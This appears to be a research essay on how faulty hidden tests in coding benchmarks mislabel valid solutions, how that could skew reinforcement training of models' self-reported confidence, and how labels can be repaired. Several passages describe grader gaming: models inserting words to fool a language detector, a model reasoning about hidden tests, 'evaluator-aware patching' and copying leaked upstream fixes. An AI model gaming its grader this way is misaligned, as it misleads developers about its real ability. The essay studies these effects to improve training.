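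Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher than training on the original ones. On SWE-bench Pro, training on the original tasks did not help. Adding tests to the audited tasks to catch wrong solutions made no detectable difference. This result is weak evidence about false positives, because the new tests caught only about a quarter of the wrong solutions that passed, and the benchmarks' own tests can't show whether a model writes fewer such solutions.

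The gap appeared late in training. On 100 separate development tasks, the models trained on the original and audited sets performed similarly for the first 40 steps. The model trained on the original set reached 52.5% at step 30 but fell to 48.0% by step 80, little better than its starting score of 46.8%, while the model trained on the audited set ended at 53.0%. The benchmark scores in the table come from each run's best point on the development tasks, so they leave out most of this decline. Yang, Zhu and colleagues saw something similar in mathematics, where accuracy on correctly and wrongly labelled problems rose together at first and then diverged. One explanation is that a model first learns skills that help on every task and only later learns the quirks of individual labels, though neither study establishes this for code.

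There are several reasons for caution:

- The study used one fairly small model, one training method and three runs per set. On each benchmark taken alone, some runs on the original tasks beat some on the audited ones. Averaged over both benchmarks, every audited run gained more than every original run.
- The sets differed in more than the share of wrong labels. Hard tasks in the audited set were ones that a correct fix could pass, and they supplied 6.9% of its mixed groups, against 2.6% for the hard tasks in the original set. Some of the gain may come from having more hard tasks to learn from, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.
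- The original set was already better than raw data. Zhang and colleagues had excluded badly underspecified descriptions, and had limited never-solved tasks to 15% of the set, against 54% of the pool it came from. Unscreened data might do more harm.

*The Verification Horizon* offers some independent support. Its researchers filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests before training an internal Qwen model. The filtering improved results on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

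### From code to self-assessment

None of these experiments trained a model to report on its own work, so what follows is an inference from how GRPO works. Suppose developers also reward each attempt's stated confidence q with 1 − (q − a)², where a is the label, and compare these rewards within the group. In a simplified version of the pandas example, all eight fixes are valid, two use the upstream sentence, and seven attempts state a confidence of 0.9. The eighth, which uses its own wording, states a needlessly low 0.3.

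| Attempts | Label | Reward for the report | Difference from the group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 with the upstream sentence, stating 0.9 | 1 | 0.99 | +0.51 |
| 5 with their own wording, stating 0.9 | 0 | 0.19 | −0.29 |
| 1 with its own wording, stating 0.3 | 0 | 0.91 | +0.43 |

The five accurate reports from attempts that used their own wording score lowest. The update encourages unjustified doubt almost as strongly as it encourages confidence in code with the upstream sentence. If all eight attempts had truthfully stated 0.9, the six without the sentence would each have scored 0.20 below the average. The model would learn to be confident after writing code that looks like the upstream code and doubtful after writing anything else.

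When all eight attempts at a task fail, they get the same reward for code, so the model learns nothing about code from them. It can still learn from the reward for its reports, because the confidence it states can vary between attempts. If all eight fixes are valid but rejected, and seven state 0.9 while one states 0.3, the doubtful one scores 0.63 above the average and the others 0.09 below. The model would therefore learn doubt from faulty tasks that it never solves, even though such tasks barely affected the code in Zhang and colleagues' runs. In those runs, 69% of the groups in which every attempt failed came from faulty tasks. Dropping never-solved tasks would therefore help more here than it did for code, but it would also remove hard, fair tasks on which the model could learn to admit failure.

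Much of that doubt would be justified in a weak model. Across all 142 faulty tasks, at least 19.5% of the failed attempts would have passed without the disputed checks, so up to four-fifths may have been broken anyway. A stronger model writes fewer broken solutions, so more of its learned doubt would be unjustified.

A short search found no experiment that trained self-reports on flawed labels, trained them again on cleaned ones and compared the results. The closest work is *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to state, at each step of a task, its chance of eventually succeeding. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the paper used GRPO with a reward for completing the task plus a reward for the accuracy of the stated confidence. It tried four versions of the second reward, all based on the Brier score.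 The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model did no worse at the chores.

Most of the improvement came from recognizing at the first step which tasks the model was going to fail. Telling a successful attempt from an unsuccessful one at the same task proved harder. Relying on task recognition is harmless in ALFWorld, because the simulation correctly records whether the agent completed the chore. With hidden tests as the label, a model with the same skill would also learn to recognize tasks whose tests reject valid solutions. It would then lower its confidence on those tasks whether or not its code works, because doing so gives the best score for predicting whether the tests pass.

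Zhang and colleagues' matched task sets would make the missing experiment fairly easy to run. Researchers could train one copy of a model to report its confidence on the original tasks and another on the audited ones, then ask both about solutions that human reviewers had judged valid on new tasks. If the inference is right, the copy trained on the original tasks would be less confident, particularly about solutions that differ from the upstream code in arbitrary details.

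### What research on faulty graders predicts

Some theory suggests that the code itself is fairly safe. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO with a grader that makes random mistakes. Let f be the chance that the grader rejects a correct answer and g the chance that it accepts a wrong one. What matters in their analysis is

J = 1 − f − g

If J is positive, training still converges on correct answers, though the errors slow it down, and if J is negative, training makes the model worse. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards, and learning reversed direction at J = 0, as predicted. Datacurve's estimates for SWE-bench Pro, 24% for f and 8.5% for g, give a J of about 0.68. By the researchers' reckoning, training on such labels would take about one and a half times as many steps.

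This analysis assumes that a grader is equally likely to accept any correct answer. But in pandas-53409, a correct fix passes only if it uses the upstream sentence. Rad and colleagues show that even with a perfect grader, GRPO settles on whichever correct answer was most likely at the start. If the test checks for exact wording, GRPO would presumably settle on the wording that the test accepts.

The formula gives a less reassuring answer for self-reports. If a solution is certainly valid, the label matches "it works" with probability 1 − f and "it does not work" with probability f. J for the report is the difference, 1 − 2f, which is negative when f exceeds 50%, the same threshold as for yes-or-no claims. On the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified, J lies between −0.10 and 0.22, so training would either push the model towards denying that its working code works or teach it only slowly to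 say that it does.

Wrong labels may also do more lasting damage to reports than to code. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), label errors specific to single tasks tend to average out, because each update combines many tasks, but errors that tasks share should not. Arbitrary details in code, such as a sentence in pandas or a function name in pylint, are mostly specific to one task, so the pushes towards them may partly cancel. But every valid solution that the tests reject pushes the model towards lower confidence, whatever the task.

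Egashira and colleagues studied such shared errors by building them into a grader for arithmetic problems. In the most extreme case, the grader rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B learned to insert repetitive English words that made the detector misclassify its answers. Both models still improved at arithmetic, though later than with a correct grader, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the change in behavior. A model that rates its own code can satisfy a grader that rejects working code even more easily, by stating a lower number.

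Wrongly accepted answers did more harm in these experiments. Some runs stalled below the accuracy that a sound grader produced, and others collapsed to almost no correct answers, depending on what the model had to do to trigger the error. When a model is graded on reporting whether its own code works, a test that rejects valid code leads to a wrongly accepted answer, because it rewards the false statement that the code doesn't work. It is unknown whether that would cause a similar collapse. Egashira and colleagues tested only arithmetic and name code generation as a next step.

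Researchers disagree about how much error training can tolerate. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes earlier claims that models can learn even from random rewards, partly because at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in the earlier data were not wrong. When all the answers really were wrong, a mathematics model ended up 9% worse than with clean data. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive ways to correct the reward when the error rates are known. However, a correction that uses a single error rate for all correct answers would not repair the pandas group, because there the error depends on which sentence an attempt contains.

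### A model that expected hidden tests

In one piece of reasoning that OpenAI published, GPT-5.2 thinks about its grader. The task is django-14725, the one with the `edit_only` parameter. GPT-5.2 notes that Django may have added the parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that the code it was given might predate the change. It then writes, "We will implement now. Hidden tests will check new behavior."

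OpenAI presents this as evidence that the model had seen Django's later history, not as a result of training on faulty tests. One excerpt can't show where the habit came from, but in this one the model combines a memory of the upstream code with an expectation about hidden tests. A reward like the one in pandas-53409 would reinforce that habit.

Thinking about the grader does not always help, though. In *The Verification Horizon*, an automated review of training attempts by Qwen-Turbo labelled 8.78% of them "evaluator-aware patching". Those attempts passed 56.39% of the time, slightly below the overall rate of 59.99%, while attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72.34%. These are only correlations, and a model may start thinking about the tests when it is already struggling, but they suggest that knowing the upstream answer helps much more than guessing at it.

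### Is guessing what maintainers want a useful skill?

One could argue that upstream tests teach something worth learning, because good developers adapt to the projects they work on. *The Verification Horizon* gives this some support, noting that the true intent behind a task may rest on offline discussions, project conventions or maintainers' expectations that the description leaves out. On this view, a model that learns to write warnings as the pandas maintainers would is learning to be a better contributor.

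But much of that skill doesn't depend on faulty labels. A model can learn from fair tests to find the project's other deprecation warnings and copy their style. Faulty tests also reward details that are in neither the description nor the repository, which a model can get only by remembering the upstream code or by luck. Remembering that code won't help with a user's private project or a change that nobody has made yet.

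Zhang and colleagues' results also give some evidence against the objection. SWE-bench Verified has tests with the same faults, so if training on the original tasks had taught models a general skill at guessing maintainers' choices, their scores there should have risen. But the models trained on audited tasks did better. This evidence is not decisive, because the task sets differed in other ways and 80 training steps may be too few to develop such a skill.

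The objection is stronger for moto-5137. A developer who adds paging to one list might well notice that a similar list lacks it, and the maintainers evidently wanted both. But a user who asked for one change may not want another, and the developer could instead mention the second list when reporting that the work is done.

Whether a maintainer would like a particular sentence is a separate question from whether the code works, so scoring self-assessments this way would not be justified even if guessing well made a model's code better. A model trained to treat the two questions as the same would report low confidence in a working fix to a user who had never thought about the wording of the warning.

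## Ways to repair the labels

Hidden tests produce false negatives when the behavior they check (T, in the notation of Yao and colleagues) extends beyond the behavior the task requires (P). Adding the missing requirement to the task description enlarges P until it covers T. Loosening the test, or masking the faulty assertion so that it no longer counts, shrinks T until it fits inside P. The remaining repairs leave the mismatch in place but keep it from affecting the self-assessment scores, by dropping the task or by not scoring the model's report on it.

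The table applies each repair to pandas-53409, whose test requires two particular sentences in a warning.

| Repair | Change to pandas-53409 | Effect on the label | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the requirement | The issue states the two sentences | A fix with other wording is now invalid, so its failure label is right | Someone must find every gap, and the text may reveal the solution |
| Loosen the test | The test accepts any clear deprecation warning | Valid fixes pass, and some wrong ones may too | Someone must write and check new test code |
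| Mask the assertion | The test checks for a warning and ignores its text | The same | The remaining checks may be too weak |
| Drop the task | The model never sees it | Labels on the remaining tasks are more accurate | A sound programming problem is lost |
| Withhold the self-assessment reward | The tests still decide the reward for code, but nothing scores the report | No wrong label affects the report, but the code reward is still wrong | The model gets fewer scored reports, mostly on hard tasks |

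### Adding the missing requirement

SWE-Bench Pro's builders tried to prevent the fault by having people add two fields to each issue. One lists requirements and the other describes new interfaces, such as the names and arguments of functions that the tests call. OpenAI still judged about 30% of the public tasks broken. The repairs that Dan and colleagues made for SWE-Bench Pro V2 show how that could happen:

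- The added text was incomplete. In 141 of the 731 tasks, the main defect was a test that required behavior, names or files the instruction never stated.
- The added text was sometimes wrong. In one of 15 such tasks, the interface field declared an argument of type `Element`, while the test passed a `Document`.
- A longer description cannot fix weak tests, the main defect in 34 tasks, or faults in the grading software and environment, the main defect in 247.

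The omissions and contradictions together affect 21% of the benchmark, close to the 23% to 25% that OpenAI's two reviews found after leaving out weak tests.

One omission was in a task from vuls, a security scanner, that asked for a list of installed macOS applications. The hidden test includes an application at `/System/Applications/Sample.app` whose name the scanner cannot read, and requires the scanner to report "Sample". The instruction was to preserve names exactly and trim only whitespace, so agents reported "Sample.app" and failed. Dan and colleagues added to the instruction that the program should fall back to the folder's name without its `.app` extension. All five systems they tried then solved the task, which no configuration had solved before.

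Their engineers required each instruction to mention any new behavior that the hidden tests check, without describing how the reference fix achieves it. They never edited a test to match an instruction. If a test checked an incidental detail of how the reference fix was written, they discarded the task, because stating that detail would have given the solution away. Some instructions already gave the solution away, including one that told the agent which `try` block to change and in which function.

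An automated audit flagged 387 tasks, and engineers revised them until about 700 of the 731 tasks passed. Two more audits then flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging those flags. But only 25 of the 119 repairs for unstated requirements came from flags the engineers had confirmed. The other 94 came from a final review of the whole set.

A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, tested each repair by implementing the edited instruction. The repair was kept only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This directly tests whether an independent valid solution can pass, but one attempt is limited evidence. If a test still rejects 30% of valid solutions, one blind attempt passes 70% of the time, and three independent attempts all pass 34% of the time.

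Results on the finished benchmark are better evidence. Claude Opus 5 passed all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%). Even if all four failed solutions were valid, the tests would have rejected only 0.6% of its valid solutions, compared with the 24% that Datacurve estimated for the original benchmark. Part of the difference may come from memorization, since the public fixes are older than the models.

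Weaker models also scored higher on V2. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.5-9B that passed 39.6% of the original benchmark and 70.2% of V2. It solved about 160 more tasks on V2, which has 89 fewer tasks, so more than a third of its original failures went away. Some of these failures came from broken grading software, and some of the new instructions may have made tasks easier, so not all of them were valid solutions that the tests had rejected.

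Reports differ on what V2 changed. Dan and colleagues write that they altered no reference fix and added an assertion to only one test file. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compared 71 tasks that appear in both versions and found that three, all from the project flipt, had a rewritten reference fix in V2 and new tests that the original fix does not pass.

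SWE-Bench Pro Verified, the corrected version that Aggarwal and Hu mention, took less work to produce. Its builders started from publicly reported problems. According to Dan and colleagues, they checked their 102 revisions with trial runs of models rather than human re-implementations. They also blocked access to sites where agents could find the solutions. After that, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes.

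Blocking leaks without repairing the tests could make false negatives more common. An agent that copies the upstream fix matches every arbitrary detail the tests check, but an agent that writes its own fix may not. Some of those 186 new failures could therefore be valid solutions, although nobody seems to have checked.

Liu and colleagues used a language model to rewrite issues in training data. They began with 21,099 tasks from three public collections and kept the 17,861 whose tests failed on the original code and passed with the reference fix. An agent running Qwen3.8-27B then checked whether the reference fix resolved the issue, whether the tests graded the requested change, and whether the issue stated what the tests required. To check the tests, it wrote and ran alternative fixes. It could change only the issue text.

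The agent accepted 7,500 tasks, including 1,233 whose issues it had rewritten to state what the tests already checked. It rejected another 4,028 because their tests were too restrictive or checked the wrong thing. So even with a model writing the missing text, adding requirements repaired fewer than a quarter of the 5,261 tasks whose tests went beyond the issue or checked the wrong thing.

### Loosening or masking a check

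Dan and colleagues argue that weakening a test to fit an instruction changes what the benchmark measures. That is a good reason to leave the tests alone when comparing scores with earlier results. The change matters less when training a model to report on its own work, because the label only has to reflect whether the solution is valid.

Both repairs can also let wrong code through, as the loosened tests of Aggarwal and Hu did. Whether that is a good trade depends on the model. Suppose a change lowers the rejection rate f by some amount and raises g, the chance that an invalid solution passes. With p for the share of the model's solutions that are valid, the labels become more accurate if

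p × (fall in f) > (1 − p) × (rise in g)

When 85% of a model's solutions are valid, g can rise by more than five times the fall in f before the change does harm. When only 30% are valid, the rise in g must be less than half the fall in f. Developers can therefore loosen tests quite freely for strong models but not for weak ones.

Masking needs no new test code, so it cannot introduce a new arbitrary requirement, but it works only if the rest of the test still checks something useful. In django-16667, the maintainers' test requires the string "0-0-0" for an absurdly large year. Without that comparison, the test would still call the form code, which should still crash on the original version, so the test would check only for the reported bug.

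In pylint-4551, the test file fails to load without `get_annotation` and `infer_node`, so no single assertion is at fault. Someone would have to rewrite the tests to run pyreverse and inspect the diagram. In scikit-learn-14520, even if the message were masked, the test would still require a deprecation warning and so accept only one reading of the issue. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove every disputed check from 85 tasks and succeeded on only 20.

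### Stronger tests can bring the fault back

Developers often repair weak tests at the same time, since wrong code that passes also gets a false label. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, generated extra tests for SWE-bench Verified. They first wrote tests for code near the reference fix that the existing tests never ran. Then they had a model write plausible but wrong fixes, and added tests to catch any that still passed.

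Yu and colleagues knew that such tests might copy the reference fix. They had a model look for new tests tied to that fix, such as those with fixed error messages, and rewrite them. They also ran alternative fixes that three models had judged equivalent to the reference fix, and relaxed any test that rejected one. When they inspected all 500 tasks by hand, they still found 53 whose new tests encoded details of the reference fix, and they revised or removed the assertions that did so.

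Their 10.6% false-negative figure is the share of tasks affected, 53 of 500, not the share of valid solutions that the tests rejected. It describes the tests before correction by hand, a step that someone strengthening tests at a larger scale would probably skip.

It can be hard to tell whether an added test is fair. In django-10973, the issue was a request for a database client to pass the password through an environment variable. The reference fix also converts the password to text. Twenty-five solutions that don't do this passed the original tests but fail the new one, which uses a password that isn't text. The new test is probably fair, because a user with a numeric password would hit a real bug, but the requirement comes from the reference fix, not the request.

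Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both errors together in *SWEPatchTest*. They had coding agents write tests for 619 issues, then ran the tests on 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect solutions written by other agents. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows the reported confidence that would score best for a model that is 90% sure its code works, if each agent's tests supplied the label.

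| Tests written by | Wrong solutions rejected | Correct solutions accepted | Best-scoring report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 0.71 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests caught the most wrong code but would make the worst labels for a capable model. Under those labels, a model that is 90% sure its code works would score better by predicting that it fails. Wu and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in an earlier experiment with a filter for candidate fixes. Of the fixes the filter kept, 47.8% passed the benchmark, but it discarded four-fifths of the fixes that would have passed.

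One of GPT-5.6 Sol's test suites, for the web server Caddy, shows both errors. The issue was a request to let the global setting `default_bind` accept several network addresses. The suite met the usual standard, since it failed on the original code and passed with the reference fix. But it required an error when the setting was empty, a requirement found in neither the issue nor the official tests, so it rejected a correct solution. It also did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a solution that those tests reject. The issue doesn't specify the order either.

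Lu and colleagues used the official tests to decide which solutions were correct. They had excluded tasks whose tests looked weak or tied to one implementation, which should limit the errors. If some of the remaining tests still reject valid solutions, those solutions are labelled incorrect, and a generated test that rightly accepts them is counted as missing a bug.

Stronger tests can also improve training if they stay fair. Of the tasks that Liu and colleagues rejected, 5,351 had tests that let a plausible but wrong fix pass. They strengthened the tests for 4,909 of these, adding only checks that followed from the issue or from established public behavior. They then trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the strengthened tests. The copy trained with the strengthened tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while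 the other scored at most 55.5% within 350 steps.

Liu and colleagues chose tasks where a wrong fix was known to pass the tests, so they had more labels to correct than Zhang and colleagues, whose extra tests produced no detectable gain. Most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons use a single training run.

### Finding the faulty tasks

Every repair depends on finding the faulty tasks, which is expensive to do by hand. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) puts human annotation at about $100 and an hour of work per task. An automatic auditor can read a task for less than a cent.

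SPICE, a widely used auditing tool, reads each task several times and takes the consensus, according to *SWE-rebench V2* (2026). It compares the description with a fixed list of ways an issue can be unclear, and uses a coding agent to find the code it needs to judge the tests.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* introduces ExLabel, an auditor that builds its own guidelines from tasks people have already labelled. It judges each task, compares its answer with the human label and writes a short lesson. Later lessons can correct or delete earlier ones. For a new task, ExLabel looks up the most relevant lessons, such as one warning against tests that impose details the task doesn't mention.

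The table compares the two auditors, both using GPT-5.6 Luna as the underlying model. A higher F1 is better.

| Question | Tasks | SPICE: F1 | SPICE: sound tasks flagged | ExLabel: F1 | ExLabel: sound tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the description unclear? | Python | 31% | 29% | 61% | 2.5% |
| Is the description unclear? | Seven other languages | 13% | 44% | 27% | 6% |
| Are the tests inadequate? | Python | 76% | 24% | 79% | 21% |
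| Are the tests inadequate? | Seven other languages | 36% | 48% | 40% | 30% |

ExLabel's developers ran this comparison, and their choice of tasks may have favored it. Both auditors judge tests much better in Python than in other languages. Even ExLabel wrongly flags about a fifth of sound Python tasks when it judges the tests.

The human labels are also flawed. For the Python tasks, they come from OpenAI's 2024 screening, and the comparison uses only tasks on which all three reviewers agreed. ExLabel's developers then removed 148 more Python tasks from the part about tests, mainly because the reviewers had unanimously approved tests that required an exact error message missing from the issue. People evidently overlook such checks quite often. Removing these cases also leaves an easier set, so the auditors would probably do worse on unscreened tasks.

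Exploring the repository did not solve the problem. In django-15869, the issue asks the project to deprecate a template filter, and the test requires an exact warning. Two general coding agents found other Django tests that check exact warnings and correctly concluded that this was normal for the project, but a developer can't work out the wording of this warning from that fact.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general tool, the Auto Benchmark Audit. A coding agent reads a task's instructions, environment and tests, and sometimes the record of earlier attempts. Human reviewers checked some of the serious faults that it reported, and fully confirmed 92% of 25 in SWE-bench Verified and 73% of 56 across 12 benchmarks.

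It is harder to know what such a tool misses. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently corrected 21 faults in its tasks, and the audit found 14 of them (67%), or 17 if partial matches count. Reading the recorded attempts also changed the audit's verdicts. Of the tasks in which the agent found a serious fault after reading the attempts, it found one in only 53%, on average, when it read just the task.

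Auditing tools can also disagree because they look for different things. Wang and colleagues compared PAIChecker, their tool for finding mismatches between issues and pull requests, with SPICE on 644 tasks. SPICE flagged 143 tasks, PAIChecker flagged 281, and both flagged 78. Random flagging at those rates would produce an overlap of about 62, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.10. Dropping only the tasks SPICE flagged would leave 203 of PAIChecker's 281 in the dataset, and dropping only PAIChecker's would leave 65 of SPICE's 143.

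### Dropping the task or withholding the score

Dropping flagged tasks is the simplest repair, and it can work well. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* used ExLabel to filter 5,000 training tasks, which removed 3,276. A Qwen model trained on successful attempts at the remaining tasks reached 66.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.4% when trained on successful attempts at all 5,000. Filtering with SPICE instead removed 4,124 tasks, and the resulting model reached 57.6%. These models only imitated attempts that passed, so rejected valid solutions were left out of training but never penalized. The results therefore don't show how dropping tasks would affect a model penalized for each failure.

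Liu and colleagues also found that 7,500 tasks their audit accepted trained a better model than 7,500 it rejected from the same collections. Ordinary unfiltered data contains many sound tasks, so this comparison doesn't show how much filtering improves on it. In their longer runs, the 4B model scored 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified after training on the accepted tasks, compared with 62.0% in an earlier run on unfiltered data from one collection. Both scored 38.3% on the original SWE-Bench Pro. On this evidence, the gain from dropping tasks is real but modest, though the runs also differed in several settings.

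A good auditor still leaves some wrong labels. Suppose 22% of tasks are faulty and their tests reject 55% of valid solutions, close to the upper estimates for SWE-bench Verified. If an auditor finds 89% of faulty tasks and flags 4% of sound ones, as Aggarwal and Hu's models did on clear cases, removing the flagged tasks lowers the faulty share to about 3%. For a model whose solutions are valid 95% of the time, the share of failure labels given to valid solutions then falls from about 70% to about 25%.

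Dropping a faulty task also removes the model's chance to learn the programming it involves. Developers could instead keep the task, reward the code as before and leave the model's report unscored. *SWE-rebench V2* already includes quality information with each task so that users can filter them, and a training program could use this information to decide which reports to score. No published study appears to have tried this.

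Whether developers score a confidence report has to depend on the task and not on the test result. A pass on a strict test is still good evidence that the code works, but if developers score only the passes, every scored report on those tasks has a label of 1. The model then does best by claiming 100% confidence whatever it believes, so training would reward unjustified confidence instead of unjustified doubt.

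Strict tests are more common on long tasks, so withholding the score also gives the model less practice at judging its work on those tasks, where it needs practice most. Its confidence on long tasks would then depend on how well a skill learned mainly on short ones carries over.

The code reward also remains wrong, so a group like the one in pandas-53409 would still teach the model to reproduce the upstream sentence. Masking the assertion where possible, and withholding the score only where masking fails, would avoid some of these problems.

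Very clean tasks can leave too few failures to show whether a strong model recognizes its own. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, a model that passes 99.4% of tasks could report 99.4% confidence every time and get a Brier score of 0.006 without judging any of its solutions. Such a benchmark can still show that a strong model's failure labels are trustworthy.

### Practice in reporting ambiguity

Adding requirements to task descriptions has a drawback that doesn't appear in benchmark scores. Users will keep writing vague requests, and a model trained only on complete descriptions will never have seen a task where the right report is "this works if you meant A". If someone rewrote scikit-learn-14520 to ask for deprecation, the label would be right, but the model would no longer have to recognize that the maintainers might want something else. Dropping ambiguous tasks has the same drawback.

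Loosening the tests leaves the task description vague and doesn't reward a model for stating its assumption, since a solution passes either way. Withholding the score also gives no reward for stating it.

When an engineer repairs an instruction by adding a sentence, the sentence records what the original left open. Developers could give the model the original instruction, grade its code with a test that accepts any reasonable choice, and reward the model for reporting the open point. In the vuls task, a good report would say that the program keeps the `.app` suffix when it can't read an application's name. Developers could check the reports against Dan and colleagues' 119 repairs and the 1,233 issues in Arctic-SWE.

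Most of the additions to SWE-Bench Pro V2 would be poor material for this, because they state an exact value, string, ordering or signature that the tests enforce. Users rarely need to know these details, and a model rewarded for listing them would write longer but no more useful reports. Someone would first have to pick out the additions that change what a user sees.
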